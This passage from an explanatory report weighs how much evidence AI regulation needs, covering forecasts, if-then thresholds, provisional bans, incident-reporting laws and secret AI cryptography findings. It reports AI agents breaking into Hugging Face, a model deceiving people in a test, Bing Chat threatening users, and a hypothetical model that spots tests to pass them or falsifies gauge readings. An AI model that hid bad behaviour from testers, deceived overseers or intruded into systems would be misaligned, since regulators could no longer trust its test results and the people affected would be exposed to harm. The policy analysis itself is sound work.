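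Under the usual methods of scoring forecasts, a person could exaggerate every rare danger a hundredfold and still look like an excellent forecaster. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001, a difference of only about 0.0001 even though the first forecast was a hundred times higher. For an everyday event that does happen, the scores for forecasts of 60% and 70% differ by 0.07, about seven hundred times as much.

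Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful whatever the true probability of catastrophe is. This rules out a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would do more harm than good if the danger were negligible. Their argument also rules out confident claims that the risk is low, because the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% depends on personal judgement as much as the experts' 3% does.

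### What accurate forecasts of AI progress can prove

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the forecasting tournament, scored the short-term questions that had resolved by then. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters had missed by more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

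These results weaken a common objection to the advocates, that they always exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do. They also weaken the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk to the extent that it assumed slow progress.

But those questions were about what AI would be able to do, which is only part of an estimate of extinction risk. The earlier example of Tokson's method multiplied a 50% chance that somebody builds a superhuman AI, a 20% chance that its goals conflict with human interests and a 10% chance that it then wipes people out, for a result of 1%. If rapid progress raises the first figure to 90%, the result is 1.8%. The other two figures could still be wrong by a factor of ten, and testing AI on mathematics would not reveal the error.

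Faster progress might also affect the later steps, but people disagree about whether it would make disaster more or less likely. Researchers would have less time to learn how to control AI, but they would also have more capable AI to help them, and Kaplan expects the same systems that could design a virus to produce vaccines against it.

In the tournament, people who feared extinction were not clearly more accurate on the short-term questions than people who did not, so accuracy about progress so far has not shown who is right about extinction.

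The two camps disagree most about the probabilities and least about the incidents. The table shows each camp's typical view. Where neither has commented on a study, the entries are based on the standards they use elsewhere.

| Evidence | Catastrophic-risk advocates | Rights and reliability critics |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Strong: developers are losing control | Strong for computer intrusion, weak for extinction |
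| AISI's test | Strong: a model tried to deceive real people without instructions to do so | Moderate: the filters were off |
| Written tests of dangerous knowledge | Moderate: an early sign of what AI could help people do | Weak: answering questions is not laboratory work |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Limited: old models and few successes | Strong: it measured what people could do |
| METR's estimate of faster research | Strong: the acceleration has begun | Moderate at most: outsiders cannot check the main evidence |
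| Theory of how AI pursues goals | Strong: recent incidents partly match it | Weak: faulty training could explain the same behaviour |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Strong: even experts' forecasts were too low | Moderate: they concern abilities, not harm |
| Probabilities of extinction | Moderate: imprecise but too high to ignore | Very weak: nobody can check them |

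## What standard of evidence could both sides accept?

Both sides of this dispute appeal to evidence, but they disagree about what counts as evidence and how much a government may do while waiting for it. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risk, in September 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The bill's supporters thought they had evidence too, from tests and predictions.

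### The argument over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues proposed, in effect, that the more a policy commits a society, the better the evidence of risk should be. A labelling rule would need little evidence, far less than a ban.

Bommasani and a larger group, including Narayanan, developed the argument in 2025. They counted more than recorded injuries as evidence. They pointed out that medicine relies on randomised trials while economics also accepts theoretical forecasts, and that nobody has yet settled which kinds of evidence are credible for AI. They wanted governments to consider *marginal risk*, the danger a system adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. They also wanted laws that generate evidence through tests before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers,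 who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its model properly.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a reply to the 2024 version, argues that a high standard of evidence will lead governments to neglect some dangers, because the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, because plaintiffs could use the document in court. A clean record can also mislead people, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

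Casper and colleagues also suspect that some people who ask for more evidence want delay. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the speakers. The speakers were a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a scientist opposing action on climate change in 1990, and Lofgren and her colleagues in 2024. The striking resemblance doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong, because an official who had asked for more evidence before vaccinating 40 million Americans against swine flu in 1976 would have sounded the same and been right. A better test for stalling is whether the person supports measures that would produce the evidence they ask for.

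Bommasani's group passes that test, at least in the 2025 version. Casper and colleagues had complained that the earlier version's milestones were too vague to act on and that five of its authors had not disclosed industry ties. The 2025 version disclosed such ties and recommended specific measures, many of which Casper and colleagues also want.

Casper and colleagues also distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules help produce the missing science. So even these critics of "evidence-based"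 policy do not claim that ignorance is a reason for a ban. They list 15 process measures, from registering large models to reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains, they think governments cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting without enough of it is also risky. Officials who act early may impose useless or unnecessary rules, and those who wait may leave society unprepared. They must choose before anyone can tell which mistake is more likely.

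This is worse than ordinary uncertainty because AI models change quickly. If every good study, like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, describes models that companies have since replaced, a government that waits for good studies of current models will never get them. One option is to decide beforehand what will happen if particular evidence appears.

### What California learned from tobacco and oil

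After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern advanced AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that evidence of harm can include more than harms already observed. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which people can predict would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The example works less well for superintelligence, which is not as well understood as a bomb.

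The historical cases are more useful. By 1954 the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually made the companies' documents public, and a 1998 settlement committed the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

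Oil companies instead hid projections of future harm. In 1968, a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Smokers were already dying when tobacco companies concealed what they knew, whereas oil companies concealed a prediction. People worried about documented harm and people worried about anticipated harm can therefore each find a precedent here, and the remedy for both is to let outsiders check what a company knows. Bommasani and colleagues call this "trust but verify", but caution that AI companies may not have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. A sceptic could add that the researchers chose cases in which the warnings had proved correct,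 so the cases cannot show how often early warnings are right.

A third case concerns the effects of delay. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had pointed out the weaknesses years earlier, when the network was small. By the time commercial companies took over the network, changing its basic design would have been far harder.

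### A threshold fixed in advance

Legislators can write a rule that automatically restricts any model that produces a specified result in a specified test. Bommasani and his co-authors favoured such "if-then" rules in 2025 because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on how to respond to it. Someone who is sure that no AI could ever take over a power grid should expect to lose nothing by agreeing to ban any AI that does so in a test.

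AI companies already set thresholds for themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI had said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders have to take the company's word that the safeguards are adequate, because it wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response, tasks that a law could assign to somebody else.

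Suppose a law for the invented waterworks forbids anyone to connect a model to a real plant if it disables the limit on the chlorine dose in three or more of 50 simulated runs. One model would disable the limit 2% of the time, and another 12% of the time. If the second model recognised three out of every four tests and behaved well in those, its rate in the tests would fall to 3%.

| Model | Rate in the tests | Chance that the law stops it |
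|---|---|---|
| Disables the limit 2% of the time | 2% | 8% |
| Disables it 12% of the time and never recognises a test | 12% | 95% |
| Disables it 12% of the time but recognises three tests in four | 3% | 19% |

The threshold works well until the model can tell it is being tested, at which point a dangerous model usually passes. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect an evaluation, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions models that change their behaviour depending on the context. Testers can make simulations more realistic, but more capable models may also get better at spotting them.

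A threshold also covers only the dangers somebody thought of. A model that left the chlorine alone but falsified the gauge readings would pass all 50 runs.

### A provisional ban with a review date

International trade law already has a standard of this kind. A World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets a country restrict a product provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

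The EU did something similar with neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides. In 2013 its food safety authority found that some uses put bees at high risk and that data on other uses were missing. The European Commission restricted three of the chemicals and committed to start reviewing new evidence within two years. In February 2018 the authority reported that most outdoor uses posed a risk to bees, and later that year the EU banned all outdoor use of the three. The early restriction protected some bees in the meantime, but the authority took more than four years to reach its conclusions.

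Some provisional bans are never resolved. In 2003 the EU provisionally banned five growth hormones in cattle while it looked for more complete information, and the ban is still in force. Officials who can keep a ban by doing nothing have little reason to finish the research. Legislators can change this with a sunset clause, which ends the ban on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it.

For a narrow use of AI, they could even write down what the research must find. In the invented ban on talking toys for children under six, legislators might ban the toys for three years but exempt a supervised trial in which 3,000 children each use a toy for a year. If none of the children were seriously harmed, legislators could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm was below about one in a thousand a year. Those who considered that rate acceptable could let the ban end. They would still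 have to decide what counts as serious harm, and a year might be too short to detect harm that develops slowly.

Nobody could run such a trial for superintelligence, because a single bad result might kill everyone. A review would have to rely on theory and evidence from weaker systems. A provisional ban therefore works best when people can safely study the banned technology on a small scale.

### A burden of proof that shifts after a warning

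A law could also put the burden of proof on the government at first and shift it to the developer once a specified warning appears. This is a compromise between a rule that allows bans only after people have been harmed and the IDAIS scientists' proposal, which puts the burden on developers from the start.

In 2025 Anthropic voluntarily applied a standard under which, after a warning, developers take precautions unless they can rule out the danger. In February it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, designed for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it added those safeguards to the new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading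 developers took precautions that year for the same reason. They acted even though nobody had shown that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Suppose a law required a developer to provide evidence that a model no more than doubles a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical laboratory task. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not have met this standard, because its 95% range went up to 2.62. A trial with the same best estimate, 1.4, would need roughly 480 people instead of 153 to bring the top of that range down to two. A leading company could afford this more easily than a university, but either might finish after the model was out of date.

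A developer may be unable to meet the burden of proving safety however safe its system is, in which case the law is in effect a ban. Nobody has specified an experiment that would count as proof that a superintelligence is safe. A developer that designs its own study also has an interest in the result, so somebody independent would need to check it.

A company could avoid the burden by not looking for warnings, or avoid a threshold by not running the test. Both designs therefore need laws that require companies to look for warnings, run the test and report what they find.

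### Laws that create the missing record

Several American states now require companies to report failures, so officials don't have to rely on journalists to learn of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who raise concerns. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, will require annual independent audits of large developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for any state.

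If a company reports no incidents, officials cannot tell from the report alone whether none occurred or the company failed to look for them. An auditor could help by checking whether the company ran the tests it had promised and whether its staff passed on what they saw.

California's record will still have a large gap because of how the law defines an incident. The law counts theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if somebody dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophe that has happened. The only category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and this excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it.

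A near miss could therefore go unreported. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so the company might have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. The time limit for reporting also starts only when a company discovers the incident, and OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages weeks before they understood them. A record built on this definition would be more useful to people who want to count victims than to people who want early warnings. Legislators could improve the record by adding serious near misses, and by asking how often people use each model so that officials can calculate rates.

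California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. This protects trade secrets and may encourage companies to be frank, but most citizens will have to trust officials who have read the reports.

### Evidence the public cannot see

On 2 December 2026 the American government asked the public for much more trust than that when it announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet one of them, the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects government secrets, urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Outside experts said there was no evidence that AI had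 cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", but would not identify the algorithms. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

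This evidence is a dangerous ability shown in a test. Unusually, outsiders cannot examine the test, so much depends on how much the British confirmation adds. Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not say whether British mathematicians checked the work independently or relied on the Americans' assessment. If each agency would wrongly approve a false result 5% of the time, and they checked independently, both would approve a false result only 0.25% of the time. If the British relied on the Americans' assessment, the figure would still be 5%.

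The NSA's secret judgements about encryption have not always served the public. In the 1970s IBM, after consulting the agency, kept secret its reasons for designing part of an encryption standard called DES the way it did. Critics suspected a hidden weakness, but around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that the design resisted it. In 2006, however, the government approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, and documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the agency had deliberately built in a weakness.

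People can sometimes check a secret discovery without learning the secret. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can see whether it recovers the keys. An independent panel could make new keys and ask the company to break them. Success would prove that the company can break the algorithm without revealing how, although it would reveal which algorithm was weak. This test doesn't work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run. A computer-checked proof can help there, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

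The secret evidence has already led to a halt. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was considering further rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, limit what commercial AI users could do to find weaknesses, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the effort to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA's effort fits Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks of an extraordinary intervention better than Sanders and Casar's bill does, because it is precautionary, restricts researchers who have attacked nobody, and began without a vote in Congress.

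A confirmation like Whitehouse's could reasonably justify an urgent, temporary measure, such as telling banks to replace an algorithm or asking laboratories to stop for a few weeks. It is not enough for a lasting ban, because it shows only that the discovery is real. Supporters of a ban would also have to show that stopping the research would prevent more attacks than it would allow, and people can debate much of that without knowing the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that independent experts also oppose the controls.

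European law suggests how a court could handle secret evidence. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over suspected links to terrorism. The court accepted that authorities may have security reasons for keeping evidence from the person concerned, but held that they may not keep it from the judges. The Pfizer test also requires reasons that a court can examine. A ban based on secret evidence could meet that standard if judges and independent experts saw all of it, the public received a summary, and the ban expired unless legislators renewed it.

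### Who could accept which design?

A shifting burden of proof has the best chance of winning support from both camps. Wang, Kapoor and their colleagues (on predictive systems) and the IDAIS scientists already want a stronger rule that puts the burden on developers from the start. The two camps would choose different warnings to trigger the shift, but a law could include both. Rights and reliability critics might choose a higher error rate for one group of people, while catastrophic-risk advocates might choose a model that evades its monitoring.

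Thresholds would be harder to agree on. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a result that outsiders can reproduce is much harder to reject than a forecast. They might still oppose a restriction based on such a result because they think limits on capabilities are brittle. Many catastrophic-risk advocates would accept thresholds for hacking or biological weapons if legislators set them well below the level that could cause a disaster. They would not rely on a threshold for superintelligence itself, because the first system to cross it might cause a catastrophe that leaves no chance to test another.

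Provisional bans appeal to both camps, though for different technologies. Europe's data protection authorities have asked for precaution against facial recognition, and the Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that could end once its conditions are met. But a ban with a review date would disappoint the sponsors of the American bill, who want to ban superintelligence permanently.

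Some opponents of regulation would refuse all three. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, does not want new kinds of AI rules until people understand the marginal risks. Castro of ITIF would accept audits and incident monitoring, but he considers a ban on superintelligence a mistake. On the other side, Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse because they want to stop the work before anybody builds a system worth testing.

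Evidence about accuracy would not persuade every rights group either. The groups that supported San Francisco's ban objected to government face surveillance itself, so an error threshold would only have determined when police could start using it.
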